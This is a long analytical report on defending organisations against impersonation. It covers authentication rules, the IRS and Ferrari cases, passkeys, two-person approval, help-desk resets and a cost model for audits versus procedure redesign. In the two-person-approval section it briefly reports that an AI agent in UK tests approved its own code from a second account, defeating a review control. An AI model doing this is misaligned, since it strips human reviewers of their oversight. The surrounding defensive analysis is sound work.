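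The 2025 edition also bars agencies from verifying identity with questions about personal facts, but lets them keep the questions as part of a fraud programme, where a wrong answer can raise an alarm. An earlier edition had already withdrawn security questions because the answers were often "private but not secret", as NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains.

The rules favour phishing-resistant login, which a false website can't capture and reuse. NIST defines it as working "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Agencies must require it of staff, contractors and partners who use federal information systems. A six-digit code from a text message or an app doesn't qualify, because a false site can relay it, as TA419's did. NIST forbids sending login codes by email. It also no longer accepts login requests that a user approves with a single tap on a phone, because attackers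 have sent repeated requests until the user approved one to stop them.

### The IRS questions

In 2014 and 2015, impostors got past the personal questions protecting Get Transcript, a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) web page where taxpayers could download their tax records. According to the IRS, the impostors had to know facts such as a taxpayer's Social Security details, date of birth, filing status and street address, then answer several questions that normally only the taxpayer could answer. They had already stolen this information from other organisations. The IRS noticed in May 2015, after many of its confirmation emails proved undeliverable.

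*The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, gives figures for the first 224,688 attempts. Impostors supplied the basic facts correctly in 151,943 of them, and in 124,870 of those, or 82 percent, they also passed the questions. Some of the rest failed only because of system errors, so the true rate may be higher.

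The value of a correct set of answers as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(pass if genuine) / P(pass if impostor)

Even if every genuine taxpayer had passed the questions, the ratio would have been 1/0.82, or about 1.22. An official who was 90 percent sure that a visitor was genuine would have been only about 92 percent sure after the visitor answered correctly.

Asking several questions is less safe than it looks. If an impostor can find each of three answers with probability p, the chance of finding all three is p³, which is 34 percent at p = 0.7 and 86 percent at p = 0.95. This formula assumes that finding one answer makes the others no easier to find. A stolen file containing all three answers violates that assumption. If an impostor has a 70 percent chance of holding such a file, the chance of passing is 70 percent rather than 34 percent.

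More questions would also shut out more genuine people. According to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), about 22 percent of legitimate taxpayers failed the IRS's process. If genuine people got each question right 92 percent of the time, about 78 percent would pass three questions and 61 percent would pass six. An impostor who could find each answer 95 percent of the time would pass six questions about 74 percent of the time, more often than the real person.

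The IRS eventually estimated that impostors might have accessed 724,000 accounts and that it had paid out $490 million on suspect tax returns linked to the breach. The agency had rated the page as low risk. In July 2014 one user had tried to get through 902 times in 24 hours, and nobody had acted on the logs.

### The question that ended the Ferrari call

A personal question worked much better at Ferrari in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes how an executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, on an unfamiliar number. A caller who convincingly copied Vigna's southern Italian accent then said he was using another phone because the matter was so sensitive. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone, apologised, and said he needed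 to identify the caller. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The IRS's questions concerned old facts that other organisations had on file. The Ferrari question concerned a recent conversation, and the executive thought of it on the spot, so the impostor could not have prepared for it. But an impostor who had read the two men's messages might have known the answer. A help-desk worker who has never met the engineer has no such conversation to ask about. The executive also asked only because he was already suspicious, and a better clone might not have aroused his suspicion.

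His question would have protected Ferrari more reliably if staff had routinely asked it of every caller with an unusual request. Hanging up and calling Vigna's usual number would also have checked the caller's identity, without relying on either man's memory.

### Logging in with a passkey

A passkey replaces a password, which is a shared secret, with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key creates a signature, a number that nobody can produce without that key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

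1. When the engineer sets up a passkey for the laboratory's login page, his phone or security key creates the pair. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the laboratory.
2. When he later logs in, the laboratory's server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. His browser tells the device which web address is asking. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address, and he unlocks it with a fingerprint or a PIN.
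4. The device signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

Passkeys defeat a false login page because they are tied to the real site's address. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, allows only the site that created a credential to use it. On TA419's false OneDrive page, the browser would have passed the false address to the device, which would have found no passkey for it. An eavesdropper can't reuse an old login either, because the next challenge will be different.

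Some passkeys conveniently sync between a person's devices through an online account, but whoever takes over that account may get the passkeys too. At its highest level of assurance, NIST allows only keys that cannot leave the device. That rule makes sense for people who can access model weights, but a synced passkey would still be a large improvement for a minister's aide.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. Passkeys suit any request that the recipient can turn into a login. For example, if the aide has to log in to a shared folder with a passkey to get tomorrow's briefing note, the policy official doesn't need to judge whether an email asking for it is genuine.

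### Checking through a second channel

Many requests arrive by phone or message and can't be put behind a login, but the recipient can still verify them through a separate channel. The FBI advises anyone contacted by someone claiming to be an official to find a phone number for that person independently and call it. If a known contact appears on a new number or app, the recipient should confirm the change through the old one.

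The source of the number matters most. An impostor will supply a number to call back, and a search engine may turn up one that an impostor has planted. The finance officer should use the number already in the department's directory and end the first call before dialling. The check fails if the impostor also controls the second channel, for example after persuading a mobile operator to redirect the person's calls. Taking over a second channel is harder than sending a message, so the check is worth making for payments to new accounts, introductions and sensitive documents.

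Some of the FBI's other advice is weaker. The agency suggests looking for distorted hands in a video and listening closely to a caller's tone, but acknowledges in the same notice that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Listeners in the voice-cloning studies did too badly for that advice to be much help.

Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, argues that organisations should treat a sensitive spoken request like a login. Someone who asks for an unusual payment during a video call might have to approve a prompt on their phone or read out a one-time code. The principle is sound, but the examples are risky. The FBI tells people never to give such a code to anyone, and NIST has rejected simple approval prompts. Training staff to read codes aloud would teach them to do what impostors ask. It would be safer for the requester to log in to the payment system and enter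 the request there.

### Verified contacts and agreed phrases

In messaging apps, anyone can choose a display name and photograph, as the person who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal did. Signal and WhatsApp let two users compare a long number derived from both accounts' keys. If the energy minister and the ambassador compare the number when they meet, the ambassador knows which account is the minister's. A new account in her name will have a different number, and the app will warn him if the number for the old account changes.

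The comparison has to take place outside the chat, since an impostor would confirm whatever number the ambassador sent. A change in the number is often innocent, since a new phone can cause one. The method has a more serious gap on Signal. If someone tricks the minister into linking an extra device to her account, that device shares the account's key and the number stays the same, so she should check her list of linked devices from time to time. Contact verification suits group chats and long exchanges with outsiders, but it proves only which account is writing, not who is holding the phone.

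Families can check a caller's identity without any technology by agreeing on a secret word, as the FBI recommends. This would suit the minister's husband or the engineer's parents, who have no security office to call. The word works only if nobody writes it in a chat that an impostor might read. The person who receives the call should never say it first, since the caller may be an impostor, and the family should choose a new word after any use. This method would work less well in an office of 50 people, where somebody would soon put the word in an email.

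### Signed approvals

A login proves that the right person is present, while a signed approval also proves what they agreed to. The approver's device signs the exact contents of the request, including the amount, payee and account number. If an impostor changes one digit, the signature no longer matches and the system refuses the payment. The finance officer doesn't have to decide whether an email about the hotel deposit sounds like the aide, because an email can't carry out the payment.

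The same method can authenticate changes to code. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the group TeamPCP posed as legitimate maintainers to submit changes to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Software projects often display whatever author name a contributor types. A project that accepts only signed changes can check whether they were signed with a maintainer's key.

Signatures do not stop an approver from agreeing to something harmful. Priya, the engineer's teammate, might sign a change because a cloned voice told her it was urgent. Malicious software on her laptop might show her one request while her key signs another. High-stakes requests should therefore appear in plain words on a separate device, and a phone call should not be able to replace the written reason for the change.

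### Two-person approval

Requiring a second approver limits the damage when an impostor deceives the first. Anthropic applies this rule to sensitive access. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person, and that such permissions expire after a set time. These accounts show that the laboratories have the rule, but not how often staff bypass it or how carefully the second approver checks requests.

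The care matters, as a short calculation shows. The chance that an impostor gets both approvals is

P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first did)

If a request needs two approvers, and an impostor can persuade each of them 20 percent of the time, the chance of persuading both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, when they decide separately. If the second always agrees with the first, the chance is 20 percent, and the second approval adds no protection. The colleagues on the Arup video call similarly looked like independent confirmation but were not.

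A laboratory can keep the decisions separate by having software pick the second approver and hide the first decision until the second approver has decided. The software should also tie each account to one employee. The Mythos 5 agent in the UK tests endorsed its own code from a second account, which would satisfy any rule that counts accounts instead of people.

The rule slows requests down, particularly at night, when the only other qualified person may be asleep. A laboratory can accept that delay for copying weights or opening access to an unreleased model, because mistakes there are hard to undo and requests should be rare.

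### Matching methods to requests

The three invented people in the list of requests need several of these methods, but some of their requests need only a different route.

| Request | Redesigned procedure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister joins a private group chat | Members admit only accounts they have verified in person | Someone links a device to her account |
| Minister wants an introduction | Ambassador calls her office on a number he already has | He skips the call out of politeness |
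| Aide asks for the briefing note | Official puts it in a folder that requires a passkey | Aide's laptop is infected |
| Aide asks for a payment to a new account | Signed approval, plus a call to the hotel on a known number | Approver signs without reading |
| Aide adds a phone to the minister's account | Minister approves it from a device she already uses | She has lost all her devices |
| Engineer needs a replacement security key | Spare key, or two recovery codes from different sources | Help desk makes an exception |
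| Engineer wants a change to access rules | Signed request and a reviewer chosen by software | Reviewer trusts the engineer's reputation |
| Engineer opens an account on an unreleased model | Two-person approval that expires | Both approvers rely on the same false story |

The table omits requests for an opinion or a technical explanation, because no recipient will run a formal check before every friendly conversation. For those requests, a laboratory can limit what staff discuss. Staff might discuss published work with anyone, but unreleased methods only in the laboratory's own systems, where a login has already identified everyone.

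### Help-desk resets

Criminals have repeatedly bypassed strong logins by calling the help desks that can reset them. MITRE ATT&CK records that Scattered Spider got IT help desks to reset passwords and the tokens used for a second login step. Another group, LAPSUS$, gained access to privileged accounts by calling help desks with information it had already gathered.

In April 2025 attackers hit the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that it would lose roughly £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that a third party was involved. The Co-op, another British retailer, suffered an attack the same month. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then urged companies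 to review how help desks check the identity of staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with high privileges.

Like RAND, NIST regards the replacement of lost credentials as a weak point. It partly blames the cost of running call centres, which pushes organisations towards cheap checks. For accounts that require two proofs of identity, its rules offer three ways back in:

- The user supplies two recovery codes from different sources, such as a printed code kept in a drawer and one sent to a registered phone.
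- The user supplies one recovery code and logs in with a device they still have.
- The user goes through the original identity check again.

A code sent by text expires after ten minutes. Whichever method the user chooses, the system must notify the account owner, so that the real owner learns of a fraudulent reset. An employee number and a manager's name would not be enough under these rules. NIST does allow other methods, including a conversation with a support agent, if the organisation has analysed and documented the risk. A careless organisation could use that exception to keep its old help-desk script.

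Better still, a backup way of logging in could save the engineer from having to call at all. NIST advises encouraging every user to keep at least two ways of logging in, and a second security key in a locked drawer costs far less than a breach. If he loses both, he could visit an office with identification, or his manager could confirm his identity in person. No help desk worker should be able to override these steps alone. That would make it harder for an impersonator to talk their way past them.

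Impostors also call employees. MITRE ATT&CK lists several groups that posed as IT support to get staff to visit false login pages or install remote-control software. The laboratory can tell staff that its help desk will never ask for a code, and that they should end any unexpected call and ring the desk themselves.

### Weaker logins, exceptions and outsiders

Even if the engineer uses a passkey every day, the login page may also accept a password and a texted code from people who can't use their passkeys. An impostor can then set up a false page that collects the engineer's password and code instead. NIST's second level of assurance requires services to offer phishing-resistant login but lets them offer weaker methods beside it. A laboratory that adopts passkeys therefore remains vulnerable to this attack until it turns the weaker methods off, which it can do first for people with privileged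 access.

Exceptions for senior people undo these protections in the same way. A chief executive who finds security keys tiresome may ask for a simpler login, or expect the finance team to act on a voice message while she is travelling. She is also the person impostors would most like to imitate. Once staff know that she skips the checks, a caller who demands to skip them sounds more like her, so an impostor who acts impatient may not need a good voice clone.

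Real emergencies happen, so it is better to plan an urgent procedure in advance. It might require two people from a short list, leave a record that someone reviews the next morning, and be fast enough that a genuine executive would use it. The executive could also tell staff publicly that she will never penalise anyone for calling her back to verify a request. The ambassador in the table has a similar problem, because questioning a minister feels rude unless the minister has asked to be checked.

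People outside the minister's department remain the hardest to protect, because the department can't set their procedures. It can tell her regular contacts how she will approach them and set up verified accounts with them in advance. People who have never dealt with her office will have neither safeguard, so some impostors will still deceive them.

### Training and drills

The best evidence on phishing suggests that training staff to notice it achieves little on its own, yet much of the advice on impersonation ends with such training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, after clicking on a link.

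Trained employees failed the tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. The content of the email mattered far more, with about 2 percent of recipients falling for a request to update a password and about 31 percent for a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who completed an interactive version did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

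An earlier study at a large company, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), ran for 15 months and also found that training shown after a click did not make employees more resilient. However, employees reported suspicious emails quickly enough to help protect the rest of the company. Neither study tested phone calls from a cloned voice, and a help-desk worker with a written procedure is in a different position from a nurse reading email. Still, both suggest that it is easier to teach people one action, such as calling back or reporting a message, than to teach them to judge reliably what is genuine.

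Drills should therefore test whether workers follow the procedure. A tester could call the help desk with the engineer's employee number and his manager's name, sound convincing, and ask for a reset. The worker passes by following the recovery steps, whether or not the call seemed suspicious. A few successful drills are weak evidence that the desk is reliable. If it handles 20 test calls correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, since a desk that failed that often would handle 20 calls without a mistake about 5 percent of the time.

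The laboratory should tell staff that drills take place and should not punish anyone who fails, because frightened employees hide mistakes. It should also measure how long genuine requests take. If an engineer waits three hours for a new key, colleagues will find a workaround, and an impostor can use it too.

### The dependence on public-key cryptography

Passkeys, signed approvals and the keys in messaging apps all rely on public-key cryptography. A toy version of RSA, one widely used method, shows why it depends on mathematics. Suppose the engineer's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and his private key is 7. To sign the number 4, his device raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

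4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16

Anyone can check the signature 16 with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4

The check returns the original number, so the signature is genuine. But anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. If someone found a fast method, they could forge the engineer's signature without stealing his device or deceiving anyone.

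The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 made this more than a theoretical worry. The companies said that the weaknesses they had found lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but that they posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether passkeys are affected. The newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist future quantum computers, avoid the weaknesses because they rest on different mathematics. In 2024 an advocate of passkeys told Biometric Update that generative AI "cannot spoof public key cryptography". That is still right about imitation, but AI can evidently help to find flaws in the mathematics.

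Going back to passwords would not help, because passwords also travel over internet connections that public-key cryptography protects. The remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies backed the US government's call to speed up the change, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose phones, browsers and accounts hold many of the world's passkeys. The FIDO Alliance has working groups on adding the new methods to its standards. SecurityBrief US reported that Yubico, which makes security keys, had demonstrated an early prototype key that produced post-quantum signatures.

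Logins are less exposed than encrypted messages during the change. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them years later, but a recorded login is useless because the server will never repeat its challenge. A laboratory's logins are therefore safe as long as it replaces its keys before anyone can forge a signature in practice. It should ask its suppliers now which security keys can be updated and which it will have to replace.

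Some older methods don't depend on this mathematics. A call to a known number, an agreed phrase, a printed recovery code and two people meeting in person would all still work if signatures failed. A laboratory could rehearse them for the few requests that could do the most damage, such as copying the weights, so that it could still handle those requests during a week when it had to stop trusting its keys.

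## Choosing between exposure audits and authentication redesign

Drills, spare keys and second approvers take money and staff time, and so do exposure audits, so a security office that can't do everything at once has to choose what to do first. OPSEC planners make this choice during risk assessment, the fourth step of the OPSEC process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that planners ask what effect a countermeasure would have, what would happen without it, what would happen if it failed, and what new indicators it might give an adversary. Even rough numbers make the answers easier to compare.

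### A formula for yearly loss

The expected yearly loss from impersonation of one person is

yearly loss = N × A × G × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, and A is the chance that the recipient believes the impostor is the real person. G is the chance that a recipient who is fooled grants the request, and H is the average harm from a granted request.

A and G are separate because a recipient can believe an impostor and still not grant the request. The Ferrari executive who asked about a book doubted that the caller was his chief executive, so that attempt failed at A. A policy official might fully believe a fake email from the minister's aide but be able to share the briefing note only through a folder that requires a passkey, so that attempt would fail at G. Exposure audits mainly lower A by leaving impostors less material, while authentication redesign mainly lowers G because the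 recipient's belief is no longer enough.

### Four worked cases

All the inputs below are invented. The energy minister attracts 20 attempts a year. Her voice and opinions are widely available, so A is 0.9, and an audit lowers it only to 0.85. A granted request costs $1 million on average. The infrastructure engineer attracts five attempts a year. He is little known, so A is 0.3, and an audit lowers it to 0.1. A granted request costs $20 million because he has privileged access.

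An impostor can use either name on recipients inside or outside the impersonated person's organisation. The organisation can set procedures for inside recipients, but outside recipients, such as a foreign minister or a policy analyst, follow their own. Before any changes, both groups grant 5 percent of the requests they believe are genuine. Redesign lowers this to 0.5 percent for inside recipients, because the organisation can require a passkey or a second approver, but only to 4 percent for outside recipients, whom it can do little more than advise.

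The minister's starting loss is 20 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $0.9 million. The engineer's is 5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $1.5 million.

| Person imitated and recipients | Starting loss | Loss after an audit | Loss after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, inside | $0.9m | $0.85m | $0.09m |
| Minister, outside | $0.9m | $0.85m | $0.72m |
| Engineer, inside | $1.5m | $0.5m | $0.15m |
| Engineer, outside | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1.2m |

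Redesign saves more in three of the four cases. The audit wins only when an impostor poses as the little-known engineer to outsiders.

Losses would also be much more frequent for the minister than for the engineer. Her starting figures imply 0.9 successful impersonations a year, so her office would soon notice a problem. The engineer's imply 0.075 a year, or one about every 13 years. A laboratory that waited for a loss before acting would probably do nothing to prevent his impersonation, although his expected loss is larger.

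### The break-even rule

Both measures start from the same loss, so the better one is whichever leaves the smaller fraction of it. If neither measure changes N or H, the audit saves more when

(A after the audit) / (A before) < (G after redesign) / (G before)

N and H cancel out, so the security office doesn't need to know how many attempts to expect or what a stolen technique is worth, the two numbers it would find hardest to estimate. The audit leaves 94 percent of the minister's A and 33 percent of the engineer's. Redesign leaves 10 percent of G inside and 80 percent outside.

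The rule also gives the value of A at which the two measures would tie:

| Person imitated and recipients | A before | A after the invented audit | A needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, inside | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Minister, outside | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Engineer, inside | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Engineer, outside | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

No audit could make the minister so unfamiliar that only 9 percent of recipients would believe a good imitation of her. For the engineer and outside recipients, the audit beats redesign largely because redesign does so little. The audit only has to push A below 0.24, which even a modest one would do.

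### Changing the inputs

The engineer's audit may be less effective than these figures assume. In the earlier example of his ten traces, the changes blocked only one of three requests. If each request contributed equally to A, A would fall to 0.2 and the audit would leave a loss of $1 million, which is still slightly better than redesign with outside recipients. If better cloning software needed less material and A rose again to 0.25, the loss would be $1.25 million, and the audit would do worse than redesign in all four cases.

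Redesign is just as easy to overrate, because exceptions undo it. Suppose a tenth of inside attempts go through an exception, such as a chief executive's right to skip the checks, where G is still 0.05. The average G is then

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095

This almost doubles the engineer's remaining loss after redesign, from $0.15 million to $0.285 million. If exceptions covered more than about 26 percent of attempts, the audit would be the better choice for him even inside the laboratory. The share of genuine requests that use an exception is a poor estimate of this percentage, because impostors, unlike most employees, look for exceptions.

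An impostor could use the engineer's name both inside and outside the laboratory. If a share s of his expected loss comes through outsiders, redesign on both sides leaves 0.1 + 0.7s of the total, while the audit leaves a third. The two tie when s is one-third. An outsider can't reset his password or change the laboratory's access rules, so H should be smaller outside than the table assumes, and his true share is probably below one-third. But deceiving an outsider can also lead to losses at the laboratory. MITRE ATT&CK notes that an attacker may take over accounts at one organisation and use them to impersonate people to another. An intruder in a policy analyst's mailbox could write to the laboratory from the analyst's real address.

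Attempts are the least stable input. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a fraud campaign of more than a million emails impersonating the recipients' chief executives. Each asked the accounts payable department for nearly $50,000 and included an invented invoice and a forwarded conversation. If one email in 100,000 had worked, the senders would have collected about $500,000. Such a campaign can make money even when A × G is thousands of times smaller than the minister's 0.045. A security office should therefore estimate bulk and targeted attempts separately and add the results, because a value of A that describes a careful imitation does not apply to a million bulk emails.

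Either measure can also change whom impostors target. Suppose impostors make five attempts a year on the engineer's colleagues and five on outsiders, and the laboratory redesigns only its own procedures. The total loss from impersonating him falls from $3 million to $1.65 million. If the impostors then make all ten attempts on outsiders, the loss returns to $3 million. This is the worst case, because it assumes that outsiders can do as much damage as colleagues, but the laboratory still has reason to watch for more attempts on outsiders after an internal redesign.

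A laboratory can estimate A and G from drills if the tester asks each worker afterwards whom they thought they were talking to. Drills can't confirm a figure as low as 0.5 percent, however, because the laboratory would need about 600 drills in which the worker believed the caller and still refused to be 95 percent confident that G was below it. Estimates of G after redesign will therefore rest mostly on reasoning about the procedure, including its exceptions.

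### Adding the costs

Suppose each of 2,000 employees asks the help desk to replace a credential or add a device three times a year, and the redesigned procedure takes an extra half an hour of staff time. At $100 an hour, this costs

2,000 × 3 × 0.5 × $100 = $300,000 a year

Suppose also that an audit takes 100 hours of work by the auditor, the tester and the person, or $10,000. For outside recipients, redesign means paying someone $100,000 a year to verify contacts' accounts and answer their questions. Using the same invented costs for the minister's department and the laboratory, the yearly savings after costs are:

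| Person imitated and recipients | Audit | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Minister, inside | $0.04m | $0.51m |
| Minister, outside | $0.04m | $0.08m |
| Engineer, inside | $0.99m | $1.05m |
| Engineer, outside | $0.99m | $0.2m |

The ranking stays the same, but the margin in the engineer's inside case is now small. If the new procedure took 40 minutes instead of 30, it would cost $400,000 and the audit would rank above it.

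That comparison understates the value of redesign because it weighs the full cost of a procedure that protects 2,000 people against the benefit of protecting one engineer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that a single countermeasure can cover more than one vulnerability. If ten engineers faced the same risk, the new help-desk procedure would save $13.5 million for $300,000, while ten audits would save $10 million for $100,000. Each additional engineer would add about $10,000 to the cost of the audits but almost nothing to the cost of the help-desk procedure.

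Some harms don't fit into the table, such as the person's loss of privacy, the public's loss if a minister gives fewer interviews, and the delay to an urgent repair at night. They matter most when the two measures save similar amounts, as in the case of the minister and outside recipients, where the difference is only $40,000.

### Adopting both measures

Because the formula multiplies A and G, the two measures together save less than the sum of their separate savings. For the engineer and inside recipients, an audit alone saves $1 million and redesign alone saves $1.35 million, but together they save $1.45 million. The audit removes two-thirds of the loss in either case, but redesign cuts that loss from $1.5 million to $0.15 million, so adding the audit saves only another $0.1 million.

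The second measure costs as much as it would alone but saves less, so it may no longer be worthwhile. After redesign, the engineer's $10,000 audit still saves much more than it costs. The minister's audit would cost more than it saves, because it would lower her inside loss only from $90,000 to $85,000. In the engineer's outside case, redesign is the second measure, and once an audit has cut the loss to $0.5 million, redesign saves another $0.1 million, which only covers its cost.

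If an office will eventually adopt both, the order affects only its losses until both are in place. An audit might take a month and a redesign a year. On the invented figures, auditing the engineer's exposure while the laboratory works on its procedures would save about $0.9 million during that year. It therefore makes sense to start with quick fixes, such as taking down a photograph of a staff badge, as long as the audit doesn't use up the money or attention that the redesign needs. That is a real risk, because an audit produces a satisfying list of deleted items while the help desk still accepts the same proof of identity.

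### The argument for putting redesign first

The general argument for redesigning authentication is that an impostor needs little material, nobody can withdraw recordings and writings that are already public, and an organisation can change what it accepts as proof of identity.

The first premise is well supported for voices. Most of the cloning systems in the recording-length studies did well with less than half a minute of speech. Xavier cites an experiment in which three seconds gave an 85 percent match with the speaker, though the score is hard to interpret without knowing the software's scale. *ClearMask* (2025), a study of ways to protect recordings from cloning, notes that attackers can also capture speech from phone calls and online meetings, which an audit of public traces can't prevent. The premise is weaker for private knowledge, such as which list the minister discussed with the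 ambassador.

The second premise is true of a copied speech or a leaked email, and partly true of data-broker records, since removal services deleted only about half of what they found. It is false for traces that are very recent or about to expire, and it doesn't apply to traces that don't exist yet. A 23-year-old who joins a laboratory may never have given a recorded talk, so advice on what to publish takes little effort and comes in time. An audit of a 50-year-old professor mostly lists material that it is too late to protect.

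The third premise matters most, but it holds only for recipients who follow the organisation's rules. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes emails sent to outside policy researchers, and Anthropic's internal procedures had no bearing on whether those researchers replied.

So the argument works only with a fourth premise, that the dangerous requests go to people whose procedures the organisation controls. Requests for password resets, access to model weights and accounts on unreleased models do go to such people, so an organisation with limited money should fix those procedures before it pays for anyone's audit. For requests to outsiders, the argument mostly fails, and the choice depends on how much an audit can lower A.

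Redesign also remains more effective as AI improves. If imitations of the minister became perfect, A would rise to 1 with or without an audit, so the audit would save nothing. After redesign, her inside loss would rise only from $0.09 million to $0.1 million. An organisation that redesigns its procedures therefore doesn't have to predict how good voice clones will be in three years.

### What audits can do that redesign can't

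The break-even rule assumes that an audit changes only A, which undervalues audits in some cases. MITRE ATT&CK notes that impersonators usually begin by gathering information about their victims and the victims' organisations. Some of that information helps them decide whom to imitate. Two North Korean groups on Casoria and Romano's list looked up people's jobs and connections, then posed as recruiters to reach software developers or defence staff.

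Suppose a laboratory has 20 similar engineers, and only two can reach the model weights. If professional profiles and staff pages don't reveal which two, an impostor who picks a name at random chooses one of them a tenth of the time. If imitating the others does no harm, the average harm per attempt is a tenth of what it would be if the impostor knew which two had access. Withholding that information reduces harm as much as redesign inside the laboratory would, without any change to its procedures.

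Hiding who has access protects a laboratory to the extent that impostors have to choose whom to target. Casoria and Romano's software could help them choose by profiling all 2,000 employees for about $320, and participants in their study rated its guesses about their own access at work 4.57 out of 5. An impostor could also try all 20 engineers. In a July review of email threats, Microsoft (2026) described an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Hiding who has access therefore helps most against a careful attacker who fears that a clumsy attempt will alert the laboratory.

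Audits can also make an impostor's story less convincing. In Francia and colleagues' survey, workers said they would open the link in an email that used only their workplace about 74 percent as often as in one that used every detail. By the break-even rule, an audit that removed everything but the workplace would be slightly better than redesign with outside recipients, which leaves 80 percent. But 74 percent is close to the best possible result, because colleagues publish many of these facts and a real audit would miss some. If an audit achieved half the reduction, it would leave 87 percent and be worse than redesign.

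How an email used the facts seemed to matter too. When a named sender mentioned the worker's real coworker, 47.3 percent said they would open the link, compared with 31 percent when the email came from a department. Francia and colleagues warn that they did not assign these senders at random, so the emails differed in other ways. About a third of workers' comments on an email's relevance were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. An audit that leaves an impostor with only partial or outdated information may therefore help, because the impostor will have to guess.

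Some of the harm doesn't depend on a recipient granting a request, so the formula leaves it out. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of the risks of synthetic speech, includes harassment that combines a cloned voice with leaked or scraped personal data, and false audio that provokes real violence or manipulates an emergency response. The engineer's home address didn't help with any of the requests on his list, but a stranger could use it to threaten his family or send armed police to his door. No change to the help desk's procedures would prevent that. Removing an address from data brokers only partly reduces the danger, but for a person who has received threats, that reduction can justify an audit without calculating A.

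### Giving outsiders a way to check

The remaining weakness is recipients who are not bound by any organisation's rules. John Moolenaar's committee could make it easy for anyone who received an email in his name to call back before opening the attachment, but could not require them to do so.

A laboratory could list one official phone number and one email address on its main website for checking whether messages from its staff are genuine. The page could also state what staff will never do, such as ask an outsider to sign in to a shared document to read an invitation.

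The value of such a route depends on how many people use it. In the invented cases, redesign lowers G outside from 0.05 to 0.04, as would happen if one in five of the recipients who would have granted the request checked first and every check exposed the impostor. For the minister, a contact route would beat the audit if more than about one in 18 checked. For the engineer, two-thirds would have to check, which seems very unlikely among busy people who have received a flattering invitation.

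The laboratory can raise that share by telling its regular contacts about the route before they need it, and by having staff mention it in their own first messages to strangers. An outsider who has read "please check this with our front desk" in several genuine emails may notice when a later one discourages checking. Because an impostor can copy that sentence and add a false number, the sentence should send recipients to the laboratory's website for the number.

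A badly designed official route can leak information about a laboratory's staff. If the person answering the phone confirms that someone works there, a stranger could read out a list of names and learn who does. It is safer for the desk to take the caller's details and a copy of the message, ask the employee privately whether they sent it, and reply only about the message. The page should not list direct numbers for people with privileged access. A department that publishes a minister's official number reveals almost nothing, because the public already knows where she works.

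Speed matters as much as discretion, because an analyst who waits three days for an answer will probably reply to the message in the meantime. A desk that also warns other likely recipients can protect several people when one raises a doubt. AsiaOne quoted Lynne Parker as saying that she knew of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. Proofpoint published its account of the campaign almost three months later. The campaign had fewer than ten targets in a small field, so a short warning in July might have reached most of them.

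Parker had left the White House, so an outsider who doubted one of the emails had no obvious office to call. Governments and laboratories could keep answering such questions for at least a year or two after someone leaves, by forwarding the message to an address the former employee has given them. A former official can also publish contact details on a personal website or through a new employer. This makes her slightly easier to find, so an audit would record it as added exposure. The increase is small for someone whose name and career are already public, and the contact details let recipients check a message through a channel the impostor doesn't control.
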